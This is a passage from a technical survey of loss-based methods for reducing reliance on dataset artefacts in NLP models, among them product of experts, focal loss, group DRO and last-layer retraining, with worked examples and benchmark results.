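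Zhang and colleagues' results weakly support them on that point. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.01 or 0.02 made the hypothesis almost useless for predicting the label, while 0.1 left much of the artefact in place. Accuracy on SICK and JOCI was higher with 0.1, whichever dataset the model had trained on. Default assumptions may explain this, but so may the extreme weights that stronger balancing requires, which make training depend on a few examples, some of them mislabelled.

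## Changing the loss when the artefact is known

Zhang and colleagues used a hypothesis-only model to weight each training example. In 2019 several research groups made a bias-only model, which predicts from the artefact alone, part of the loss itself. This requires knowing the artefact well enough to build such a model, or at least to mark which examples contain it.

### Leaving the artefact to a second model

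The researcher first trains the bias-only model on input that should not be enough for the task, such as the hypothesis without its premise. The researcher then freezes this model and trains the main model, computing the loss on the two models' combined predictions. After training, the main model is used without the bias-only model.

The simplest combination multiplies the predictions. If the main model gives label $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the bias-only model gives it $b_k$, the combined probability is

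$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

and the loss is $-\log \hat{p}_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. This is called a product of experts.

In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 hypotheses with "never" are contradictions. The bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. If the main model could use only this word, standard training would teach it the same probabilities. When trained on the product, it minimises the loss by giving each label one third, because the combined prediction is then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which already matches the data. If it also learned the bias-only model's probabilities, the combined probability of contradiction would be 0.97. That is too high when only 80% of these hypotheses are contradictions, so the average loss would go up.

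Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, derive the product from an assumption about the data. Let $x_b$ be the artefact in an example and $x_{-b}$ everything else. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x_b, x_{-b}) \propto p(y \mid x_{-b})\; p(x_b \mid y, x_{-b})$$

Now assume conditional independence, which means that for examples with the same label, the artefact reveals nothing about the rest of the example. The last factor then becomes $p(x_b \mid y)$, and a second use of Bayes' rule gives

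$$p(y \mid x_b, x_{-b}) \propto p(y \mid x_{-b})\; \frac{p(y \mid x_b)}{p(y)}$$

If the labels are equally common, as in MNLI, $p(y)$ makes no difference. The bias-only model estimates $p(y \mid x_b)$. The main model should estimate $p(y \mid x_{-b})$, but it can't be trained to do so directly because there is usually no way to remove the artefact from a sentence and keep the rest. Training the product pushes the main model towards that factor instead.

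The assumption is strong. It is doubtful for word overlap, for example, because the amount of overlap limits which words the hypothesis can contain.

### Weighting by the bias-only model's success

A simpler method keeps the ordinary loss and gives each example a weight of one minus the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label. Clark and colleagues used this as a baseline. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* adds an exponent and calls the result debiased focal loss:

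$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - b_{i,y_i}\right)^{\gamma} \log p_{i,y_i}$$

Here $b_{i,y_i}$ and $p_{i,y_i}$ are the two models' probabilities for the correct label of example $i$. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives standard training and setting it to 1 gives the simple weighting. The default is 2. (Plain focal loss uses the main model's own probability in the weight, so it needs no bias-only model.)

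These weights do not balance the data exactly. For the "never" examples, the simple weights give contradiction 47% of the total weight, so the word still predicts that label. With $\gamma$ at 2, contradiction has 16%, and "never" becomes evidence against it. The product avoids this problem in this example if the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate.

### One prediction under four losses

Suppose that for some pair the main model gives contradiction, neutral and entailment probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the bias-only model gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The products, normalised to sum to 1, are about 0.947, 0.032 and 0.021. The loss depends on which label is correct.

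| Correct label | Cross-entropy | Product of experts | Reweighting | Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.693 | 0.054 | 0.069 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 1.20 | 3.45 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

If the label is contradiction, the artefact gives the right answer, and all three debiasing losses are close to zero. If the label is neutral, this is a minority example. The reweighted loss and debiased focal loss are then slightly below cross-entropy, while the product loss is almost three times as large as cross-entropy.

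The losses also change the main model differently. A classifier computes a raw score for each label before converting the scores into probabilities. The slope of the product loss with respect to the main model's score for label $k$ is $\hat{p}_k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the correct label. In the neutral case, the slope for contradiction is 0.95, compared with 0.50 for cross-entropy and 0.475 for reweighting. The product loss therefore pushes the contradiction score down about twice as hard as the other two. Reweighting cannot push harder than cross-entropy because it multiplies the cross-entropy slope by a weight between 0 and 1.

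He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, got the same product by adding the two models' raw scores, so that the main model learns only what the bias-only model has left unexplained. They point out that the main model learns nothing from an example when the bias-only model is certain and right, because the gradient is zero, and that training proceeds as usual when the bias-only model gives every label the same probability.

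Training is slow because easy examples contribute so little. He et al. trained BERT for eight passes through the data instead of four, and smaller models for 80 instead of 30. They also tried deleting every example that the bias-only model got right, but this reduced in-distribution accuracy much more than the product did.

### Learning when to use the bias-only model

An artefact can be reliable in some examples and useless in others. Clark and colleagues therefore let the main model adjust the influence of the bias-only model for each example, a method they call learned-mixin:

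$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\left(1 + e^{w \cdot h(x)}\right)$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, $h(x)$ is the main model's final internal representation of the example, and $w$ is a list of weights learned along with the rest of the model. Because $g$ is always positive, the model cannot reverse the bias-only prediction. When $g$ is 1, the method is the ordinary product, and when $g$ is close to 0, it is essentially standard training.

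The second case is a loophole, since the main model can learn the artefact itself and set $g$ near zero. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

$$R = \lambda\, H\big(\text{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big), \qquad H(z) = -\sum_j z_j \log z_j$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all labels have the same probability, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the bias-only prediction of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 1.10 if $g$ is 0 and 0.39 if $g$ is 1, so the penalty is larger for ignoring the bias-only model than for using it. The penalty's strength needs tuning, and Clark and colleagues chose it on the test sets, so their results with the penalty look better than they would in practice.

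### Three artificial artefacts

To find out when each loss works, Clark and colleagues added artefacts to MNLI by putting a token, "0", "1" or "2", at the start of each hypothesis. Each token stood for one label.

- In "Indicator", the token matched the correct label 80% of the time.
- In "Excluder", it matched only 3% of the time, so it nearly always ruled out one label.
- In "Dependent", a second token at the end of the hypothesis marked whether the first was informative. In 80% of examples the first token matched the label nine times out of ten, and in the rest it was random. The bias-only model saw only the first token.

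The main model was a recurrent network without BERT-style pre-training. The table shows its accuracy on test data with a random first token. The last row gives a ceiling, the accuracy of a model trained on data where the token was also random.

| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
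| Learned-mixin | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 76.8% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| No artefact in training | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

All the losses worked well on Indicator. Reweighting did little on Excluder, because the bias-only model can rule out one label but cannot choose between the other two. It gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5 in nearly every example, so nearly every example gets the same weight. The few examples whose correct label is the ruled-out one get a weight of 0.97, less than twice the weight of the others. This is far too little to offset their rarity, as it raises their share of the total weight only from 3% to between 5% and 6%.

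This particular weight is partly responsible for the problem, which Clark and colleagues attribute to reweighting in general. Weighting each example by one divided by the probability, as Zhang and colleagues do, would balance Excluder exactly, but each minority example would then count about 16 times as much as an ordinary one.

On Dependent, the product corrected too much. The bias-only model does not receive the second token, so it gives the label indicated by the first token a probability of about 0.79 even when the first token is random. The main model does receive the second token and can use it to identify examples where the bias-only model is likely to be wrong. In those examples, it learned to lower its own probability for the indicated label to cancel the error in the product. The bias-only model is absent at test time, but the main model still makes this correction. It gave the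 indicated label an average probability of 22.5%, when it should have been about 33%.

Learned-mixin solved this problem as intended. Its $g$ was 0.00 when the second token marked the first as random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The indicated label got 34.5%. A $g$ above 1 makes sense because the bias-only model's 0.79 is too low for examples in which the token is right 90% of the time.

### Lowering confidence instead of the weight

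The product and the weighted losses all reduce what the main model can learn from examples that fit the artefact, although most of these examples are perfectly good. *Mind the Trade-off* proposes a method called confidence regularisation, which keeps every example at full weight and changes its target. First, a BERT model with standard training serves as a "teacher". For each example, let $t_k$ be the teacher's probability for label $k$, and $\beta$ the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. The new target for label $k$ is

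$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-\beta}}$$

A second BERT model then learns to reproduce these targets instead of the original labels. Suppose that, for a contradiction example, the teacher gives contradiction a probability of 0.96 and the other two labels 0.03 and 0.01, while the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability $\beta$ of 0.9. The targets become 0.43, 0.30 and 0.27. The second model still learns that contradiction is the most probable label, but the loss now penalises it for predicting that label with high confidence. For a minority example with a $\beta$ of 0.05, the targets are almost identical to the teacher's output.

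Both parts of the method contribute. Over five runs, the average score on HANS was 61.1% for standard BERT, 64.4% for copying the teacher's output without softening it, 65.3% for using the softened probability of the correct label as an ordinary weight, and 69.1% for the full method. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on matched MNLI fell from 9.0 to 5.4 points.

### Results on HANS, FEVER and SNLI

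The experiments on natural artefacts date from 2019 to 2022 and mostly use BERT, so their scores are out of date but still useful for comparing the losses with one another. For HANS, all three studies below used a bias-only model based on measures of word overlap and similarity between the premise and the hypothesis.

| BERT's accuracy on HANS | Clark and colleagues | *End-to-End Bias Mitigation* | *Mind the Trade-off* |
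|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.4% | 61.9% | 61.1% |
| Reweighting | 69.2% | – | – |
| Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | – | 69.3% | – |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| Learned-mixin | 64.0% | – | – |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 66.2% | – | 64.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | – | – | 69.1% |

Every method helped, but learned-mixin, the most elaborate, did worse than simple reweighting, even though it had done best on all the artificial artefacts. Clark and colleagues noticed that results varied a lot between runs and suspected that the more complicated losses made this worse.

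Training with the product of experts lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by 1.3 points in Clark and colleagues' experiment, 0.3 in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation* and 1.6 in *Mind the Trade-off*, whereas confidence regularisation did not lower it. *Mind the Trade-off* traced much of the drop to examples that the bias-only model can solve. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored MNLI accuracy, but HANS accuracy returned to its original poor level.

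In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation*, a product of experts with a claim-only model raised BERT's accuracy on symmetric FEVER from 56.5% to 66.3%, with no loss on ordinary FEVER. Debiased focal loss raised it to 64.0%, but accuracy on ordinary FEVER fell from 86.0% to 83.1%. Schuster and colleagues' earlier reweighting had reached 61.6%. The size of the gain from the product of experts is uncertain, because *Mind the Trade-off* also trained BERT this way and found a smaller one. Accuracy on version 1 of the symmetric set rose from 57.9% to 61.7%, while accuracy on ordinary FEVER fell by 2.5 points. Its claim-only model was a small classifier on top of word embeddings, so differences between the two papers' claim-only models may explain part of the gap.

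On SNLI, *End-to-End Bias Mitigation* compared BERT with InferSent, an older sentence encoder without BERT-style pre-training. The bias-only model saw only the hypothesis.

| Loss | BERT, all of SNLI | BERT, hard part | InferSent, all of SNLI | InferSent, hard part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.5% | 80.5% | 84.2% | 68.9% |
| Product of experts | 90.1% | 82.2% | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| Debiased focal loss | 89.6% | 83.0% | 73.5% | 73.1% |

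InferSent's accuracy rose more on the hard part but fell much more on the whole test set. With debiased focal loss, its accuracy was about the same on both, mostly because accuracy on the whole set fell by more than ten points. He and colleagues also found that the product reduced in-distribution accuracy more for two older NLI models than for BERT. Presumably, a stronger model can find another way to solve an easy example when training no longer rewards using the artefact, while a weaker one gets it wrong.

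Each bias-only model also protects only against its own artefact. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation* trained BERT on MNLI with a hypothesis-only model, which raised accuracy on the hard part of the mismatched set by 1.7 points with product of experts and by 1.4 with debiased focal loss. Accuracy on HANS fell by more than a point with both losses. With the word-overlap model, accuracy on HANS rose, but accuracy on the hard part rose by less than half a point.

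Multiplying the main model's prediction by those of both bias-only models gave 78.6% on the hard part, up from 77.6%, and 68.0% on HANS. At least in this case, the method can therefore deal with two known artefacts at once.

Both losses may have wider benefits. BERT models trained on SNLI with either loss were 0.2 to 3.8 points more accurate than standard BERT on ten other datasets. However, the strength of the debiasing was tuned separately for each dataset, which would not be possible with unfamiliar data. On MNLI, whose artefacts resemble SNLI's, the methods brought no improvement.

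### When most of the data fits the artefact

All of these losses depend on the examples that the artefact does not explain, and some datasets have few of these. In Quora Question Pairs, a bias-only model that uses word overlap gets almost 80% of training examples right, and it gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of them. In MNLI, the same kind of model does so for only 12%.

*Mind the Trade-off* tested the consequences on the Quora part of PAWS, where most pairs share nearly all their words but are not paraphrases.

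| Training | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, non-paraphrases | Quora, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.9% | 9.8% | 88.4% |
| Product of experts | 71.0% | 49.9% | 80.8% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 69.7% | 51.7% | 77.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 91.0% | 19.8% | 85.0% |

With the product and learned-mixin losses, BERT labelled far fewer pairs as paraphrases, whether or not they were. Confidence regularisation changed BERT's predictions less on both kinds of pair. Because so many examples were easy, most of the method's targets were close to one half for each label, which gives the model little to learn from. None of the three methods would beat a model that never answers "paraphrase" on this test.

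Confidence regularisation did better after the researchers added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training set. It reached 77.1% on the remaining pairs, compared with 71.6% for standard training on the same data. Changing the loss and adding counterexamples can therefore work better together than either does alone.

### Choosing the bias-only model

A bias-only model should capture only the artefact, but the artefact is rarely easy to separate from real information about meaning. He et al. built a bias-only model that sums each sentence's word embeddings, ignoring word order. It scored 81.2% on SNLI, compared with 61.8% for a hypothesis-only BERT. Some of its accuracy must come from real information about meaning, since the words in two sentences reveal a good deal about how the sentences are related. If the bias-only model accounts for this information, the main model gets less training signal to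 learn it.

A bias-only model can also be fitted too closely to the test. Clark and colleagues trained a reading comprehension model on SQuAD and tested it on passages with an added misleading sentence that resembles the question. One bias-only model chose the sentence most similar to the question. A second did the same but ignored pronouns and numbers, because the misleading sentences never repeat those from the question. With learned-mixin and the penalty, F1 on this test rose from 42.5 to 48.3 using the first bias-only model and to 51.8 using the second, a 3.5-point difference that came from knowing how the test was made. F1 on ordinary SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 74.1 with the first and 75.9 with the second.

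The penalty was essential in this experiment. Without it, $g$ averaged 0.13 under the second bias-only model, so the main model made almost no use of that bias-only model, and the main model's score did not improve. With the penalty, $g$ averaged 5.16.

Using a crude rule as the bias-only model is riskier with the product than with learned-mixin. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, studied another artefact in SQuAD: answers tend to be near a word that the passage shares with the question. They trained BERT only on questions whose answer is right next to a shared word, and tested it on questions with answers in all positions. They tried two bias-only models, a fixed rule that gives all the probability to words next to a shared word and a BERT model that sees only which words are shared.

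| Training | Answer just after a shared word | Answer just before a shared word | Answer contains a shared word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 90.9 | 70.0 |
| Product, fixed rule | 56.4 | 52.4 | 49.3 |
| Learned-mixin, fixed rule | 88.7 | 90.5 | 74.2 |
| Product, trained bias-only model | 84.0 | 87.6 | 73.3 |
| Learned-mixin, trained bias-only model | 86.1 | 89.6 | 74.5 |

The first two columns give F1 for positions that appeared in training, and the third for one that did not. With the fixed rule, the product made the model far worse even on the positions seen in training. Learned-mixin avoided this damage and raised F1 on the new position by about four points. With the trained bias-only model, neither method caused such damage, probably because that model's probabilities were more accurate than those of the fixed rule, which treats every candidate alike.

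The name "product of experts" is still used, but not always for this loss. For example, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses it for a method that weights examples by the bias-only model's confidence.

### Minimising the loss on the worst group

A bias-only model is unnecessary if the artefact is simple enough to mark in each example. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides MNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives the sizes of these groups in the training set, which differs from the standard MNLI training split.

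| Label | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

In standard training, the 1,521 entailment examples with a negation word supply less than 1% of the terms in the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

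$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it multiplies the weight of the current group by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's loss and $\eta$ a small constant, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then updates the model, scaling the change by the group's weight. A group that the model keeps getting wrong gains weight until the model improves on it. The model itself never sees the group labels, so it does not need them at test time.

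On its own, group DRO barely improved BERT's worst-group accuracy on the test data, which was 66.4%, compared with 65.7% under standard training. A large model can fit every training example, and once the loss is near zero in every group, the objective has almost nothing left to reduce. With either objective, BERT memorised the small groups, reaching over 99% worst-group accuracy on the training data, but did not generalise well to new examples.

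Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the model from fitting the data perfectly. Stopping training early raised group DRO's worst-group test accuracy to 77.7%. Its average accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 82.8% for standard training. Early stopping did not help standard training, whose worst-group accuracy was 66.0%. A stronger penalty on large weights, the other common remedy, worked for image models but not for BERT.

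The result also depends on letting the group weights change during training. Sagawa and colleagues tried sampling all six groups equally often, which is equivalent to fixing the group weights, and worst-group accuracy was only 64.8%, lower than with standard training. Under this scheme, each entailment example with a negation word counts 44 times as much as one without, and the model seems to have fitted the small group at the expense of the others. They prove that for simple models with a convex loss (one with a single valley), some set of fixed weights always gives the same solution as the worst-case objective. This need not be true for neural networks, and they construct a small example in which no fixed weights work.

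### Balancing the groups

Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with simpler ways of balancing the data to see whether it justified the extra effort. They tuned every method over 50 random settings and repeated each setting five times. The table gives BERT's worst-group accuracy.

| Training | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Labels sampled equally often | 68.0% | 67.5% |
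| Groups sampled equally often | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Groups cut to equal size | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 78.0% | 69.9% |

On CivilComments, simple balancing did at least as well as group DRO. More than half of the gain came from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, which requires no knowledge of the artefact. On MNLI, group DRO was more than eight points ahead of every other method. Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is because the artefact helps with so few examples. Only 7% of the hypotheses contain one of the four negation words.

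Cutting the groups to equal size leaves about 9,100 of MNLI's 206,175 training examples (4%). BERT's worst-group accuracy was no lower with this subset than with all the data. One pass through the data took 5 minutes with this method and 39 with group DRO, averaged over these two datasets and two image datasets.

Group labels mattered most for choosing among trained models. All the methods in the table used a validation set with group labels to choose the settings and when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues selected by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, averaged over the four datasets. Group DRO lost 15 points, more than it had gained over standard training. A practitioner who can label only a few thousand examples by group should therefore probably label validation data first.

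### Retraining only the last layer

Such a validation set can also be used to train part of the network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first train a network in the standard way. They then freeze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction, and train a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This step is ordinary logistic regression and takes very little time. They add a penalty that encourages the new layer to ignore irrelevant features, repeat the step on ten random balanced subsets, and average the results.

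The method assumes that standard training has already produced the features needed for the task, and that the problem is the last layer giving too much weight to spurious ones. An experiment with the Waterbirds images supports this. A network with standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. This was almost as high as the accuracy of a network trained without backgrounds (95.5%). The first network had learned to recognise the birds, but often classified them by the background when the two conflicted.

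With BERT, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% on MNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by less than a point on MNLI and by five points on CivilComments. Group DRO's published worst-group accuracies were 77.7% on MNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments, but it needs group labels for the whole training set. Last-layer retraining may have trailed group DRO on MNLI because BERT's features for negation were not quite good enough, which a new last layer cannot fix.

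Later work found that retraining the last layer helped somewhat even when the held-out data was not balanced by group. This was puzzling, because a new layer trained on the same mixture should learn the same artefact. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that standard training makes the internal representations of all the training examples in a class nearly identical and dominated by the majority group, and that using held-out data avoids this. On two image and two text datasets, including MNLI and CivilComments, the representations did not seem to converge in this way within the usual length of training.

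Group balance better explained the gains from retraining the last layer. When the held-out data had the same mixture of groups as the training data, retraining was no better than standard training, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the mixture was more even. Two variants that don't use group labels worked mostly because their weights or sampling happened to even out the groups, though fully balanced held-out data still gave the best results.

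## Changing the loss when the artefact is unknown

Building a bias-only model or labelling groups requires knowing the artefact, and a new dataset may have artefacts that nobody has noticed. Several methods avoid this requirement by assuming that a model learns artefacts early and easily, as do methods that select data by following training. The examples that a model gets right early in training, or with little capacity, therefore probably fit an artefact. Unlike the selection methods, the methods in this section keep all the data and change how much each example counts in the loss.

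Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, used an artificial artefact to test the assumption that models learn artefacts early in training. They put a number standing for a label at the start of the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs. The number matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of these pairs, depending on the version of the data. They then tracked BERT's accuracy on two test sets, one where the number was always right and one where it was always wrong. Early in training, accuracy rose to 100% on the first set and fell to almost 0% on the second, so BERT was following the number and ignoring the sentences. The effect was clearer when the number matched the correct label more often in training. The test favours the assumption, though, because few natural artefacts are as easy to learn as a number in a fixed position.

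### Plain focal loss

The simplest method lets the model's own confidence decide how much an example counts. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy on each example by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct label:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-p_i\right)^{\gamma}\log p_i$$

This loss is debiased focal loss with the weight computed from $p_i$, the main model's own probability for the correct label. Setting the exponent $\gamma$ to 0 again gives standard training. The table compares two examples at $\gamma = 2$. The slope measures how strongly the loss pushes on the correct label's raw score.

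| Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Slope, cross-entropy | Slope, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.590 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.00105 | 0.10 | 0.0029 |
| Ratio | 11 | 560 | 7 | 240 |

With focal loss, the harder example's loss is about 560 times the easier one's, compared with 11 times for cross-entropy. The difference comes from the easy example, where the slope of focal loss is almost zero. On the hard example, its slope is no steeper than that of cross-entropy.

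Focal loss comes from object detection, where easy examples can outnumber hard ones by 10,000 to one. Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022), in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, tried it on NLI because pairs that fit an artefact similarly outnumber the exceptions. They trained BERT on MNLI five times with each of six exponents, and kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss (early stopping). The table shows four of the exponents.

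| Exponent | MNLI | MNLI, hard part | HANS | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.8% | 76.1% | 52.2% | 99.6% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 54.9% | 98.6% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 74.4% | 59.5% | 92.0% | 27.1% |
| 10 | 81.8% | 73.5% | 56.2% | 19.8% | 92.7% |

An exponent of 5 raised accuracy on HANS by seven points but lowered it on MNLI, and lowered it further on the hard part of MNLI, even though the loss is meant to favour hard examples. BERT trained on SNLI also gained five points on HANS and lost two on the hard part of SNLI. At an exponent of 10, BERT labelled most HANS pairs as non-entailment, where before it had labelled most as entailment.

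Training with a high exponent also does little to make the model confident. At an exponent of 10, an example adds only 0.0007 to the loss when the model gives the correct label a probability of 50%, compared with 0.69 under cross-entropy. Rajič and colleagues found that many of the model's probabilities for the correct label clustered near 50%.

They then added HANS examples to the training data. With 100 examples, focal loss with an exponent of 5 scored 61.5% on HANS, almost the same as cross-entropy (60.8%). With 1,000, cross-entropy reached 94.2%, while focal loss reached 82.7% with an exponent of 2 and 67.6% with an exponent of 5. Focal loss hindered learning once the data contained enough counterexamples to learn from.

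Early stopping mattered more than the choice of loss. Without early stopping, cross-entropy scored 64.8% on HANS, more than 12 points higher than with it, and the best focal loss scored 65.2%. The difference between the two losses is smaller than the variation between runs, and Rajič and colleagues chose the focal loss exponent using HANS itself. Without such a test set, a practitioner would have to choose it using ordinary validation data, where an exponent of 0 does as well as any other. Rajič and colleagues conclude that focal loss alone is not a good remedy, and prefer methods that use a second model.

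Focal loss reduces an example's weight only once the main model is confident about it, and by then the model may have learned the artefact. A second model might help because it can identify such examples before the main model's training begins.

### A shallow model trained on little data

Utama and colleagues, who also developed confidence regularisation, call their method self-debiasing. It has three steps:

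1. Fine-tune a copy of BERT on a small random sample of the training data. For MNLI they used 2,000 examples and three passes.
2. Use this shallow model to predict the labels of the remaining training examples.
3. Train a new BERT model on the data with reweighting, the product of experts or confidence regularisation, using the shallow model's predictions in place of those of a bias-only model.

Stopping ordinary training early would also give a shallow model, but its confidence would be too low to separate easy examples from hard ones. After one pass through 5,000 examples, most predictions had a confidence of about 0.4. Several passes through a smaller sample raised the model's confidence. Utama and colleagues chose the sample size and the number of passes without needing a challenge set. They aimed for a shallow model that got 60% to 70% of unseen training examples right and gave over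 90% of its predictions a confidence above 0.9.

Because the shallow model may pick up several artefacts at once, the main model can lose the use of many examples. Utama and colleagues therefore weaken the shallow model's influence during training, which they call annealing. At step $t$ of $T$, they replace its probability $b_k$ for label $k$ with

$$\frac{b_k^{\,\alpha_t}}{\sum_j b_j^{\,\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}(1-a)$$

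They set $a$ to 0.8, so a prediction of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 softens to about 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08 by the end of training. If $a$ were 0, the prediction would end at one third for each label, and the loss would then be equivalent to that of standard training.

The table gives BERT's accuracy on HANS, which was 61.5% with standard training. The first column comes from earlier studies that used a bias-only model of word overlap. The shallow-model columns are averages over five runs.

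| Loss | Known artefact | Shallow model | Shallow model with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 68.6% | 69.7% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 68.5% | 66.8% |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1% | 67.7% | 67.1% |

Not knowing the artefact barely hurt results on this test but hurt them more on ordinary data. With the product, MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.7%, about two points lower than with the word-overlap model. Annealing recovered 1.2 points. Confidence regularisation again reduced accuracy the least, to 83.9%.

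On symmetric FEVER, using the shallow model raised accuracy from 63.1% to between 65.3% and 66.1%, depending on the loss, about as much as using a model built for claim-only artefacts did. In PAWS, the product-of-experts loss raised the F1 score for non-paraphrases from 17.6 to 69.4 but lowered the score for paraphrases from 48.7 to 44.1. On ordinary Quora paraphrases, the score fell from 87.9 to 77.4. BERT had become less likely to label pairs as paraphrases, as it did when researchers targeted word overlap directly.

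Annealing can also bring the artefact back. When Utama and colleagues reduced $a$ to 0 on the Quora data, full exposure to the easy examples near the end of training was enough to return accuracy on PAWS to the level of standard training.

### A small model trained on all the data

A model can also be weak because it is small. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned TinyBERT on the whole training set. TinyBERT has 4 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. They then froze TinyBERT and trained BERT in a product of experts with it. In a second version, they added ordinary cross-entropy to the loss with a weight of 0.3, so that BERT could still learn from examples TinyBERT had solved.

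Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 MNLI training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence to see what it had learned. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of those had a negation word in the hypothesis. It had predicted entailment for 51%, and in most of those the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. Negation and word overlap are the two best-known artefacts of MNLI, and TinyBERT had learned both without being told about them. Sanh and colleagues also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often led it to predict contradiction, which may be a further artefact.

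The table gives averages over six runs.

| Model | MNLI | MNLI, hard part | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9% | 46.7% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT, standard | 84.5% | 77.0% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT, product | 81.4% | 76.5% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT, product and cross-entropy | 83.3% | 77.6% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

The product more than doubled accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS, but accuracy on the other half fell by 17 points. The overall HANS score rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, about as much as with the shallow model. Adding cross-entropy kept most of that gain and recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost on MNLI. On symmetric FEVER, the product raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.0%, but results varied widely between runs.

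As with a known artefact, the product needs some exceptions to learn from. Sanh and colleagues repeated the experiment with numbers in front of hypotheses, using 20,000 examples. The product was more robust than standard training when the number was right at least 60% of the time, but the product's accuracy also dropped as this figure neared 100%.

### Upweighting the first model's errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, propose a method that uses only standard training and a list of mistakes:

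1. Train a model in the standard way, but only for a limited number of steps $T$, so that it cannot memorise the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong, the error set $E$.
3. Train a second model on all the data, with each example in $E$ repeated $\lambda$ times.

If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, the second model minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{i \in E}\ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E}\ell_i$$

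They compared it with two other methods that need no group labels for the training set. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over whichever fraction of the examples has the highest loss at the moment. Learning from Failure trains two models together. The first uses a loss that emphasises easy examples, the reverse of focal loss, so that it relies on artefacts as much as possible. The second gives each example the weight

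$$w = \frac{\log b}{\log b + \log p}$$

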